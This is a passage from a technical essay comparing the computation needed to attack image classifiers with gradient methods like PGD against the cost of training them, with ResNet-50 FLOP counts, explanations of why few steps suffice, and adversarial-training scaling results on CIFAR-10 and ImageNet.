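Training requires three calculations in each layer: the layer's output, the derivatives with respect to its input, and the derivatives with respect to its weights. A training step therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes per picture. An attack holds the weights fixed, so it can skip the weight derivatives, which no earlier layer depends on. An attack step takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) use the same count in *Adversarial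 Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They ran an operation counter on a training loop that included ten PGD steps, and its total of 27 forward passes agreed with their calculation.

The first layer is an exception. Training does not need derivatives for the pixels, so it can skip the second calculation there, but an attack needs them. Epoch AI checked this with a profiler, a program that records another program's operations. In small test networks, the backward pass in training took as much computation as the forward pass in the first layer and twice as much in the others. One test network had 150,528 inputs and nearly all its weights in the first layer. With large batches, its backward pass took about as much computation as its forward pass, so a training step on this network takes no more computation than an attack step. In deep convolutional networks, the first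 layer is a small part of the total, and Epoch AI's analysis gives a ratio of backward to forward computation close to two to one. The profiler miscounted some operations, and Epoch AI could not completely rule out a mistake, but the measurements broadly matched the layer-by-layer calculation.

Training also updates the weights, but only once per batch of pictures. According to Epoch AI, plain gradient descent takes 2 FLOP per weight and Adam, a popular alternative, takes about 18. With 25 million weights and batches of 256 pictures, even Adam's update adds less than 2 million FLOP per picture, compared with billions for the forward and backward passes.

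An attack needs only this smaller amount of computation if its code turns off the weight derivatives. Otherwise, each step takes as much computation as three forward passes, which is 50% more than necessary.

### The ratio

Let $F$ be the cost of one forward pass. Suppose training uses $n$ pictures and goes through the whole set $E$ times, each time being one epoch, while an attack on one picture takes $T$ steps. Then

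$$\frac{\text{cost of training}}{\text{cost of one attack}} = \frac{3F \times E \times n}{2F \times T} = \frac{3En}{2T}.$$

The numerator is the formula Epoch AI uses to estimate training compute. Epoch AI warns that it can be inaccurate for some architectures and training methods.

The size of the model does not affect the ratio of attack computation to training computation, because both scale with the computation in a forward pass. A network that needs ten times as much computation per pass needs ten times as much to train and to attack. A larger network therefore increases the computation for an attack relative to training only if it also forces the attacker to take more steps.

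### ResNet-50 on ImageNet

ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015, is a common reference model. Its forward pass takes about 8.2 billion FLOP for a 224 × 224 pixel image. Multiplying out the sizes of its layers gives the following count. Each block contains three or four convolutional layers.

| Part of the network | Output grid | FLOP (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 0.236 |
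| First group, 3 blocks | 56 × 56 | 1.336 |
| Second group, 4 blocks | 28 × 28 | 2.055 |
| Third group, 6 blocks | 14 × 14 | 2.929 |
| Fourth group, 3 blocks | 7 × 7 | 1.618 |
| Final fully connected layer | none | 0.004 |
| Total | | 8.178 |

Software that counts a multiplication and an addition as one operation reports 4.1 billion operations for the same network. The original design, which shrinks the grid slightly earlier in some blocks, takes about 7.7 billion FLOP. These differences change the FLOP counts for an attack and for training, but not the ratio between them.

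The standard ImageNet training set has 1,281,167 pictures, and 90 epochs is a common length of training. The cost of training is therefore about

$$3 \times (8.2 \times 10^9) \times 90 \times (1.28 \times 10^6) \approx 2.8 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOP},$$

and the cost of a 40-step attack on one picture is about

$$2 \times (8.2 \times 10^9) \times 40 \approx 6.6 \times 10^{11} \text{ FLOP}.$$

Training takes about 4.3 million times as much computation as the attack. Allowing for the first layer, which needs less computation, would lower this figure by about 1%. Attacking all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set would take about 3.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, or 1.2% of the computation used for training.

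The chips in Epoch AI's sample for 2021 had an average peak speed of about 6.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per second at 32-bit precision, and Epoch AI suggests assuming that networks other than large language models run at 40% of peak speed. Based on the counts above, one chip at that speed would train ResNet-50 in about 30 hours, attack the validation set in about 21 minutes and attack a single picture in about 0.025 seconds. The single-picture attack would take longer in practice, because its steps have to run one after another and one picture is too little work for a large chip to reach that speed. An attacker with many pictures can get closer to it by processing them together.

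Almost all of the gap between training and a single attack comes from the number of training images. Over 90 epochs, training uses the equivalent of 270 forward passes on each image, while a 40-step attack uses 80. Training takes only 3.4 times as much computation per image, but it processes 1.28 million images and the attacker may need only one. The gap is much smaller for a developer who starts from published weights and trains them further on a small collection. With 10,000 images and 10 epochs, this extra training takes 3,750 times as much computation as a 40-step attack.

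The ratio also depends on how thorough the attack is. The table compares several attacks on ResNet-50, whose training takes as much computation as about 346 million forward passes. The AutoAttack figure covers all four of its attacks run in full but excludes some minor checks. The last row uses the number of steps per image that Carlini and Wagner ran when they compared penalties.

| Attack on one picture | Cost in forward passes | Training cost ÷ attack cost |
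|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 173 million |
| PGD, 10 steps | 20 | 17 million |
| PGD, 40 steps | 80 | 4.3 million |
| APGD, 100 steps | 200 | 1.7 million |
| AutoAttack | about 8,800 | about 39,000 |
| Carlini and Wagner, 20 × 10,000 steps | 400,000 | about 860 |

An attacker can take thousands of times as many steps as projected gradient descent (PGD) usually needs and still use far less compute than the developer used for training.

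### Fixed and marginal costs

The ratio of 4.3 million compares training, which the developer does once however many pictures the classifier later labels, with an attack, which the attacker must repeat for each picture. Each prediction takes the developer one forward pass, so a 40-step attack takes 80 times as much computation as the prediction it corrupts. In general, an attack of $T$ steps takes $2T$ times as much.

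Both comparisons are correct, but they answer different questions.

| Question | Comparison | ResNet-50, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone who could never afford to train the model afford to attack it? | Training against one attack | Training costs 4.3 million times more |
| Who spends more on each altered picture? | One attack against one prediction | The attacker spends 80 times more |
| Who spends more in total? | All attacks against training and all predictions | It depends on the volume |

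Suppose a deployed classifier labels a billion pictures, using one forward pass for each. Training adds the equivalent of 0.35 forward passes per picture, so the developer uses the equivalent of about 1.35 billion forward passes in total. This is as much computation as 17 million attacks require, so an attacker who altered more than about 1.7% of the pictures would use more computation than the developer. The attacker's advantage is greatest when a few wrong labels are enough, and it can disappear when the attacker needs millions.

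The amount of computation used in training is also a poor measure of how hard a classifier is to attack. Developers use that computation to make the classifier accurate on ordinary pictures, and none of it has to go towards resisting attacks. If the weights are public, the attacker gets them for free.

Failed attempts add to the computation an attacker needs for each success. If an attack works on half of the images, each success takes, on average, twice the computation of a single attempt. This matters when comparing a reliable attack with one that uses less computation per attempt but often fails.

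### Making each attack cheaper

Some methods reduce the computation needed for each additional attack by doing a fixed amount of computation first. The simplest is a universal perturbation, a single pattern that an attacker can add to almost any picture to change the label the classifier gives it. Applying a finished pattern takes one addition per pixel value, or about 150,000 FLOP for an ImageNet picture. Because the pattern isn't tailored to each picture, it can't do better than the best perturbation for that picture within the same size limit.

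Another approach is to train a second neural network that alters a picture in one pass. In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) note that the generating networks in one earlier study had between 3.4 million and 233.7 million weights. They tried using a small image filter instead, which recalculates each pixel value from its immediate neighbourhood, as blurring and sharpening filters do. With a 3 × 3 filter for each colour, the calculation takes about 2.7 million FLOP per picture, roughly 1/3,000 of a forward pass through ResNet-50 and 1/240,000 of a 40-step attack.

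Warnecke and Rieck adjusted the filter's values using the target network's gradients, training on up to 3,000 pictures for 25 epochs. At two forward passes per picture, the largest of these runs takes as much computation as about 1,900 attacks of 40 steps. An attacker with fewer than about 1,900 pictures to attack would therefore use less computation with PGD, although training on 100 pictures raised the success rate on the network VGG-13 to 56%, from 27% with a standard edge-detection filter.

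Warnecke and Rieck give success rates of 30% to 80% for 3 × 3 filters in their abstract and 45% to 94% in their introduction. Their perturbations were large. The main experiments fixed the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of image quality, at 20 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 25 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. A budget of 8/255 allows at most 8. At this size, random noise of equal strength did better than the edge-detection filter on VGG-13, equally well on ResNet-50 and slightly worse on Inception v3. The learned filters did much better than the edge detector, but their results don't show that an attacker can match PGD with a tiny fraction of the computation. Warnecke and Rieck accept that a simple filter cannot compete with more sophisticated attacks and present it as a baseline for judging them.

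A third idea is to keep the gradient step but avoid the backward pass. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) did this by fitting a linear formula that predicts the input gradient from values inside the network partway through the forward pass. They tested it only on language models. In one test, successful attacks per second rose from 0.65 to 4.11, while the success rate fell from 12.6% to 6.8%. Fitting the formula takes a fixed amount of computation, and in another experiment they had to attack between about 1,300 and 2,100 inputs before the savings made up for it. Prediction also worked less well in attacks with many steps, possibly because the errors accumulate.

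The version of PGD that Hou and colleagues proposed in 2025 reuses layer outputs from earlier steps and needs no such preparation. It still has to compute a full first step for every picture, so it can save less computation than a universal perturbation or a filter. The reused outputs are also slightly out of date, so reusing too many makes the gradient less accurate.

These savings hardly matter to an attacker with only a few pictures, because a 40-step attack already takes a fraction of a second on a modern chip. They are more useful to someone who has to generate many perturbations, such as a developer testing a classifier or training it on perturbed pictures.

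### Comparing training time with survival time

Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, compared the cost of training a model with the cost of attacking it to test whether the model is worth deploying. They took the idea from cryptography, where researchers call an algorithm broken if an attack on it takes a relatively short time. They estimated a classifier's survival time, which is how long it withstands an attack before it gives a wrong label. For this they used survival analysis, statistical methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients live and engineers use to study how long parts last.

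Under the basic rule of Meyers and colleagues, a model is clearly broken if improving it costs more than finding an adversarial example within the allowed perturbation budget. They assume that training and attacks run on similar hardware, so that time can stand in for money. The cost of improvement is the total training time divided by the number of training pictures. Because this doesn't measure how well the model performs, they also introduced a measure that relates the cost to the failure rate.

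Dividing by the number of pictures removes $n$ from the formula above and leaves a ratio of $3E/(2T)$. For ResNet-50 with 90 epochs and a successful 40-step attack, this is 270 forward passes against 80, or 3.4 to 1, instead of 4.3 million to 1. The network counts as broken under either ratio, but under the smaller one this result depends heavily on the number of attack steps and training epochs. A successful attack of 200 steps would take 400 forward passes and would not meet the rule. The 40-step attack would not meet it either if the developer had stopped training after 26 epochs, even though the attack would still take 80 forward passes.

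The computation per picture is a reasonable measure for a developer who was going to retrain anyway and wants to know how much each extra training picture adds. The ratio of 4.3 million is the relevant measure for a developer who has to retrain from scratch in response to an attack, because that developer has to repeat all of the training computation.

Meyers and colleagues tested many combinations of networks, attacks and defences. Deeper networks survived slightly longer, but mainly because they take longer to run, which slows down every step of an attack. The extra training time far exceeded the gain in survival time. This is expected from the cancellation of $F$, since a slower network increases the computation needed for both training and attack. Meyers and colleagues concluded that the ResNet models they tested were "hopelessly insecure" against even the simplest white-box attacks.

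In the doctoral thesis *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Meyers (2025) reported that attackers can often generate adversarial examples in linear time and described this as a computational advantage over defenders. PGD is linear in this sense because doubling the number of images or steps doubles the computation.

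## Why a few gradient steps are enough

Computing an input gradient takes only about as much arithmetic as two forward passes, so an attack takes a lot of computing only if it needs many steps. One step often fools an undefended classifier, and a few dozen usually do. The number of steps depends mainly on how much the input gradient changes between the original picture and the nearest picture with a wrong label, because if it hardly changes, the first gradient already gives the right direction.

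### The linearity argument

Early explanations of adversarial perturbations blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. On that view, wrong labels might lie in tiny pockets scattered around each picture, and finding one would take a careful search. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite in 2014, that networks are easy to fool because they are too linear. Their argument runs as follows:

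1. Image files have limited precision, so a classifier should ignore changes to pixel values that are smaller than this precision. The limit applies to each value separately and doesn't tighten as the number of pixels grows.
2. A perturbation $\delta$ changes a linear score $w \cdot x$ by $w \cdot \delta$. If no value may change by more than ε, the largest possible change in the score is $\varepsilon m d$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $d$ is the number of inputs.
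3. For a given $m$ and ε, this change grows in proportion to $d$. With enough inputs, many unnoticeable changes add up to a large one.
4. Neural networks behave almost linearly near ordinary inputs, because developers build them from components that are easy to train. A ReLU network, for instance, is exactly linear wherever no unit switches between a zero and a positive output.

A perturbation that would fool a linear model should therefore fool a network too, and FGSM finds such a perturbation in one step.

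The first three points are mostly arithmetic, but the fourth is a claim about real networks. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it by altering a picture of a handwritten 4 along FGSM's direction, using different values of ε. The network's scores for the ten digits followed nearly straight lines with a few bends, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. FGSM with ε = 0.1 on rescaled pixel values also produced an error rate of 87.15% on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10.

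The researchers also attacked a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is far from linear because its units respond only to inputs close to a stored example. FGSM still caused errors on 55.4% of digits, but the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the more linear network. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and the deeper versions they tried were hard to train. They concluded that networks are easy to fool because of the same near-linearity that makes them easy to train.

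### The effect of the number of pixels

Suppose a linear score has $d$ = 150,528 inputs, as for a 224 × 224 colour picture, and every weight is either $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$. The list of weights then has a Euclidean length of 1 whatever the value of $d$. A perturbation that moves every pixel value by 4/255 in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by

$$d \times \frac{4}{255} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{4}{255}\sqrt{d} \approx 0.0157 \times 388 \approx 6.1.$$

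With random signs, the typical change is $\frac{4}{255} \times \sqrt{d \times \frac{1}{d}}$, or about 0.016. This stays the same as images get larger, while the change from chosen signs grows with the square root of $d$, the number of inputs.

| Picture | Inputs | Change in score, chosen signs | Change in score, random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.44 | 0.016 |
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 0.87 | 0.016 |
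| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 6.1 | 0.016 |
| 1,024 × 1,024, colour | 3,145,728 | 27.8 | 0.016 |

Whether a change of 6.1 flips the label depends on the original score. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the picture, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the score is typically about 0.5 for a picture of medium brightness. An ε of 0.5/388, or about 0.0013, is then enough to flip the label, which is a third of the smallest step in an 8-bit file.

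Training, however, makes the weights depend on the pictures. Suppose half of the weights are positive, and each pixel value is 0.05 above mid-grey where its weight is positive and 0.05 below where it is negative. The score is then 0.05 × 388 = 19.4, and a perturbation of 4/255 can lower it by at most about 6.1, so the label doesn't change. The linearity argument therefore requires both a large number of inputs and evidence for the correct label that, averaged over the pixels, is small compared with ε.

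### Theorems about random networks

For networks with random weights, mathematicians have proved both that the score is small and that the network is nearly linear. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied the function

$$f(x) = \frac{s_1\,\psi(u_1 \cdot x) + s_2\,\psi(u_2 \cdot x) + \dots + s_k\,\psi(u_k \cdot x)}{\sqrt{k}},$$

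where $k$ is the number of hidden units and $\psi$ is the simple function that each unit applies. Each unit's list of weights $u_i$ is random, with a length of about 1, each $s_i$ is +1 or −1 at random, and the sign of $f(x)$ gives the label. The input has length $\sqrt{d}$. They proved that, with high probability, a single step along the gradient flips the label, and that the length of this step does not grow with $d$. The perturbation is therefore about $1/\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the input, up to a constant factor.

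For 150,528 inputs, $1/\sqrt{d}$ is about 0.26%. Moving every pixel value by 4/255, a common budget, produces a perturbation about 3% as long as a picture of medium brightness, which is enough even if the constant factor multiplying $1/\sqrt{d}$ is about 12.

The proof combines three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

- The score $f(x)$ has roughly constant size, because the random signs $s_i$ make the units' contributions largely cancel.
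- The gradient also has roughly constant length, so a step of constant length is enough to bring the score to zero if the gradient stays the same along the way.
- The gradient does stay nearly the same. Each hidden unit bends the function only along its own weight direction, and these directions are almost perpendicular to one another when $d$ is large. Over a step of constant length, the gradient changes by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

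For example, suppose the score is 1 and the attacker takes a step that would lower it by 1.2 if the function were linear. If the gradient changes by at most 10% of its length along the way, the error is at most 0.12, so the score falls by at least 1.08 and the label flips.

ReLU networks are harder to analyze because a unit's slope jumps when it switches on or off. Bubeck and colleagues showed that few units switch during such a short step. With 150,528 inputs and a step of length 1, their bound on the probability that a given unit switches is about 1.3%. The ReLU theorem requires more hidden units than inputs, but not exponentially many. In simulations, a single step flipped all 10,000 test cases when networks with one hidden layer had more than about 50 inputs and 50 hidden units. Networks with up to six hidden layers also reached 100%, although they appeared to need more inputs and units.

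This work followed a 2020 proof by Amit Daniely and Hadas Shacham that many steps of gradient descent fool random networks whose layers shrink rapidly. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extended the one-step result to ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers. They also proved that the result fails for extremely deep random networks, which resist perturbation but are useless as classifiers because they compute nearly constant functions.

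Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed a much broader range of functions $\psi$. Their proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the picture. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Idan Mehalel extended the one-step result to convolutional networks, the kind most relevant to images. Their proof covers smooth versions of ReLU, and they conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLU itself.

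### Networks trained by gradient descent

These theorems describe networks before training, when they cannot yet classify anything. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks stay nearly linear after training.

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) partly extended the argument for random networks to trained ones in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*. A very wide network can be trained successfully while the weights of each hidden unit move only slightly, which theorists call lazy training. Wang and colleagues proved that one gradient step still flips the label in two-layer ReLU networks trained this way, again with a perturbation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ times the input's length. The argument still works because so few units change their on-or-off state during lazy training.

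They checked the result on networks that told handwritten 0s from 1s with less than 1% error. They shrank the pictures to various sizes between 25 and 784 pixels, and the smallest one-step perturbation that flipped the label followed the predicted $1/\sqrt{d}$ pattern. When they allowed the weights to move further during training, flipping the label took a larger perturbation.

In another experiment, they trained networks on PGD perturbations but still limited how far the weights could move. Robust accuracy dropped sharply once perturbations exceeded about $5/\sqrt{d}$ of the input's length, which is 18% for a 784-pixel image. But when they loosened the limit on the weights slightly past a threshold, networks became completely robust to PGD perturbations of 20%. So, at least for this easy task, having many inputs doesn't inevitably make a network vulnerable to small perturbations.

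Ordinary image classifiers are deeper, and training moves their weights much further, so the evidence for them comes from experiments. When Kurakin and colleagues tested FGSM on Inception v3, raising the perturbation budget well above 2/255 did little further damage, which suggests that the first gradient is reliable only over a short distance.

The training method matters too. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compared ordinary classifiers with ones trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for good choices. The classifiers trained by reinforcement learning had smaller input gradients, and the attack direction changed more from one PGD step to the next. These differences should make gradient-based attacks less effective, but they don't by themselves show that adversarial perturbations are rarer, since small or erratic gradients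 can also hide perturbations that another attack would find.

### Fragile features and other explanations

The linearity argument explains how small changes can add up, but not why a trained network gives weight to patterns that such small changes can alter. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that these patterns are useful. They define a feature as any function $g$ that turns a picture into a number. For two categories with labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst perturbation within the budget:

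$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,g(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y\,g(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A feature is predictive but fragile if it meets the first condition but does not meet the second for any positive γ. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns to use fragile features as readily as robust ones.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training picture until a standard network gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the picture to match. A slightly altered picture of a dog, for instance, might now be labelled "cat". They trained new networks on only these pictures and tested them on unaltered pictures with correct labels. The new networks scored 63.3% when the wrong labels were random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. They still scored 43.7% when every picture in a category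 received the same wrong label, so that its visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify real photographs.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%. It also found perturbations that do not fit this explanation. For each network they attacked, the researchers trained four copies from different random starting weights and measured how much each perturbation changed the copies' combined output. If the output hardly changed, the perturbation probably exploited a flaw specific to the attacked network, and they called it an adversarial bug. By a lenient threshold, 64.3% of successful perturbations were bugs at ε = 1/255, but only 0.2% were at 8/255. At the budgets researchers commonly use, attacks on ordinary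 networks therefore seem to rely mostly on features that separately trained networks share.

Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) goes further and questions whether fragile features are useful in general. It argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

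Another explanation, based on geometry, is that in some high-dimensional spaces, such as the surface of a sphere, any boundary that divides the space into two sizeable parts passes close to almost every point. Most inputs would then be close to a point with a different label. Montanari and Wu point out that this explains why adversarial perturbations are common but not why they are so easy to find, since finding a nearby point with the wrong label could still take a long search.

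Only the linearity argument leads directly to a prediction about the number of steps. The other entries in the last column are inferences from the other explanations.

| Explanation | Why small perturbations work | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Near-linearity | Many tiny changes add up | One, with little gain from more |
| Fragile features | The network uses predictive patterns that small changes can alter | Few if the loss rises steadily as the pattern changes, but not necessarily one |
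| Adversarial bugs | One network has irregular blind spots | Probably several small steps, because the blind spots are narrow |
| High-dimensional geometry | Most inputs lie close to a boundary | No prediction |

Montanari and Wu note that near-linearity and fragile features are compatible explanations. A network can respond almost linearly to a fragile pattern, so one explanation can account for the pattern's influence and the other for how easily it can be changed. Crawford and colleagues suggest that predictive features shape the loss throughout training, so the input gradient tends to point towards them. This would help explain why a simple gradient search finds them quickly.

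### When one step fails and many succeed

Near-linearity can fail to hold, most clearly in networks trained to resist FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on both ordinary pictures and pictures newly perturbed with FGSM, which reduced its error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. But later work, noted by Bubeck and colleagues, found that such networks remain vulnerable to attacks with several steps.

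Sometimes this protection disappears abruptly. *Fast is better than free* (2020) describes failed attempts at FGSM training in which accuracy under PGD dropped to 0% on the training pictures, and calls this catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a case on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 in which, around the 13th pass through the training pictures, accuracy under FGSM jumped while accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed. Someone testing with only one step would have wrongly concluded that the classifier had become more robust.

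*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) linked the collapse to a loss of local linearity. It measured how closely the input gradients at nearby points agree in direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. In a similar training run, the agreement fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass through the data. FGSM uses only the gradient at the original input, which then no longer predicts the loss well further away. In a small network with a single convolutional layer, one filter was largely responsible, and setting it to zero raised the agreement from 0.08 to 0.71.

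This is strong evidence against one step always being enough, but ten steps still take very little computation compared with training.

Testing a defence can take far more steps than fooling an ordinary classifier, because the tester wants to know whether any perturbation still works. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) report in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that current best practice is to run thousands of PGD iterations per picture. Many of these can be redundant. With a fixed step size, each new version of the picture depends only on the one before it, so a run that returns to an earlier version will keep repeating the same loop. Doldo and colleagues end the run when they detect such a loop, which greatly speeds up testing without changing the estimate of robustness.

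## What it costs to train or run a more robust classifier

To make short gradient attacks fail, a developer can add computation during training, at every prediction, or both. Adversarial training adds it during training and has produced the highest robust accuracy on record.

### One iteration of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average loss after the worst perturbation within the budget:

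$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. Developers approximate the inner one with a few steps of PGD. With the settings that Bartoldson and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, one iteration runs as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 labelled pictures.
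2. With the weights fixed, it starts at a random point within 8/255 of each picture and takes ten PGD steps of 2/255.
3. It computes the loss on the perturbed pictures, carries the derivatives back to the weights and updates the weights once.

Each weight update makes the perturbations out of date, so the program has to attack a picture again every time that picture comes up in training. For each picture, the ten attack steps take as much computation as 20 forward passes and the weight update takes as much as another three, for a total of 23.

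Bartoldson and colleagues arrived at 27 because they used a loss called TRADES, which penalizes any difference between the network's outputs on the clean picture and the perturbed one. Each update therefore involves both pictures.

| Part of the iteration | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Output on the clean picture, for use in the attack | 1 |
| Ten PGD steps | 20 |
| Outputs on both pictures, for the loss | 2 |
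| Backward pass to the weights, for both pictures | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

An ordinary iteration takes three, so adversarial training takes nine times as much computation per picture. Reusing the clean output would save one pass.

The attack takes no more computation than before, so training a ResNet-50 goes from taking 4.3 million times as much computation as a 40-step attack to taking about 39 million times as much. In return, more attacks fail. AutoAttack fools the best CIFAR-10 classifier on about 21% of the pictures that it otherwise labels correctly. An attacker who can use any picture would need fewer than five attempts on average, but for a particular picture there may be no perturbation that works.

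### How far more computation helps on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues asked in 2024 whether the weak results on CIFAR-10 came from a lack of scale. They carried out 238 training runs, using more than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in total. The eight networks behind their formulas had between 6 million and 316 million weights. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so the researchers used image generators of varying quality to make between 5 million and 100 million more for each run. They then fitted formulas to the results, the simplest of which has the form

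$$L = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited supply of both. Better generated pictures lower $E$ as well as the loss at a given size.

Training took about 7,822 FLOP per weight per picture, roughly 1,300 times the usual estimate for a language model of 6 FLOP per weight per token (a word or part of a word). Adversarial training accounts for a factor of nine. The remaining factor of about 145 is mainly because a convolutional network uses each weight at many positions in the picture.

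When the generated images are good, the formulas imply that the network and the training data should grow at about the same rate. The previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation, scored about one percentage point higher under AutoAttack. An even smaller network than the formulas imply can make sense for a system that makes many predictions, since halving the network's size added only about 10% to the training computation and roughly halves the computation for each prediction.

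The best network trained on 500 million samples, 300 million of them distinct, and used over 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. This is more than 350 times the computation used to train an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, although CIFAR-10 images are much smaller. The network correctly classified 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, the latter about three percentage points above the previous record.

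The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching human performance would take about 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 H100-class chips. The formulas did well on nearby cases, correctly predicting the loss for generators left out of the fit, and networks of the recommended sizes broke the record. The 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP estimate is less certain because it extrapolates to about a billion times the computation of the best run. It is still a good reason not to rely on scaling up the same method, but it says little about how much computation a better method would need.

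### Attacked pictures that people also mislabel

To find out why accuracy might level off, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions and then the originals. They got about 64% of the attacked versions right, which was about 25% lower than their accuracy on the originals. If people would have labelled the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

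The researchers concluded that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of the attacked pictures. Their picture-by-picture count was lower, at 727 invalid pictures, or 7.3% of the test set. They counted a picture as valid if one of the three people labelled it correctly with high confidence, or if any two of the four judges (the three people and GPT-4) labelled it correctly. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the attack had produced what looked like an object from another category, and the rest showed nothing clear.

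Without the invalid pictures, robust accuracy rises to 79.49% for the network and 96.46% for people. These percentages are uncertain because only three colleagues judged the tiny pictures. The attack also targeted the network, not the people. Still, some of the missing accuracy seems to come from the test itself. A perturbation of 8/255 can change a small picture of a horse so much that people no longer see a horse, and more training computation cannot make the label "horse" correct.

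### Current records and the loss of ordinary accuracy

The 2024 network still topped RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard in April 2026. A modified version, MeanSparse, scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but a stronger attack lowers its accuracy to 73.10%. The best ImageNet result in the model tables that *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) publishes alongside the leaderboard was 59.68% in May 2026.

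| Classifier | Untouched pictures (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255: ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255: record, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255: ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.52 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255: most robust ResNet-50 | 64.02 | 34.96 |
| ImageNet, ε = 4/255: record, Swin-L | 78.62 | 59.68 |

At least one ImageNet classifier outside these tables, a 2024 system called AdvXL, does better. It reached 71% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255 and 83.9% on unmodified images, according to *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). It has about a billion weights and trained on about 5 billion examples, over 40 times as many as a 90-epoch run on ImageNet. It improved on earlier work by more than 10 points, so scale has helped more on ImageNet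 than the CIFAR-10 results would suggest.

Robust training also makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures, which FLOP counts don't measure. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers from RobustBench with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget, 41 of the robust classifiers could be matched to a published result for an ordinary network of exactly the same design, and they were 7.9 points less accurate on average. On ImageNet the average gap was 8.5 points, but the ordinary networks were trained with older recipes, so the gap to a well-trained modern network is probably larger.

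Whether this is worth paying depends partly on how many pictures an attacker alters. Suppose that attackers alter a share $q$ of the pictures and that every mistake matters equally. The most robust ResNet-50 in the table then gets more pictures right than the ordinary one if

$$64.02(1-q) + 34.96q > 76.52(1-q),$$

which requires $q$ to be above about 26%. The same calculation for the two CIFAR-10 classifiers gives about 1.5%, although the robust one is a larger network with far more training behind it. If a deliberate error does more harm than an accidental one, the threshold is lower.

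### "Free" and fast adversarial training

The attack steps account for most of the extra computation, so the obvious way to reduce it is to take fewer steps or use each one more efficiently.

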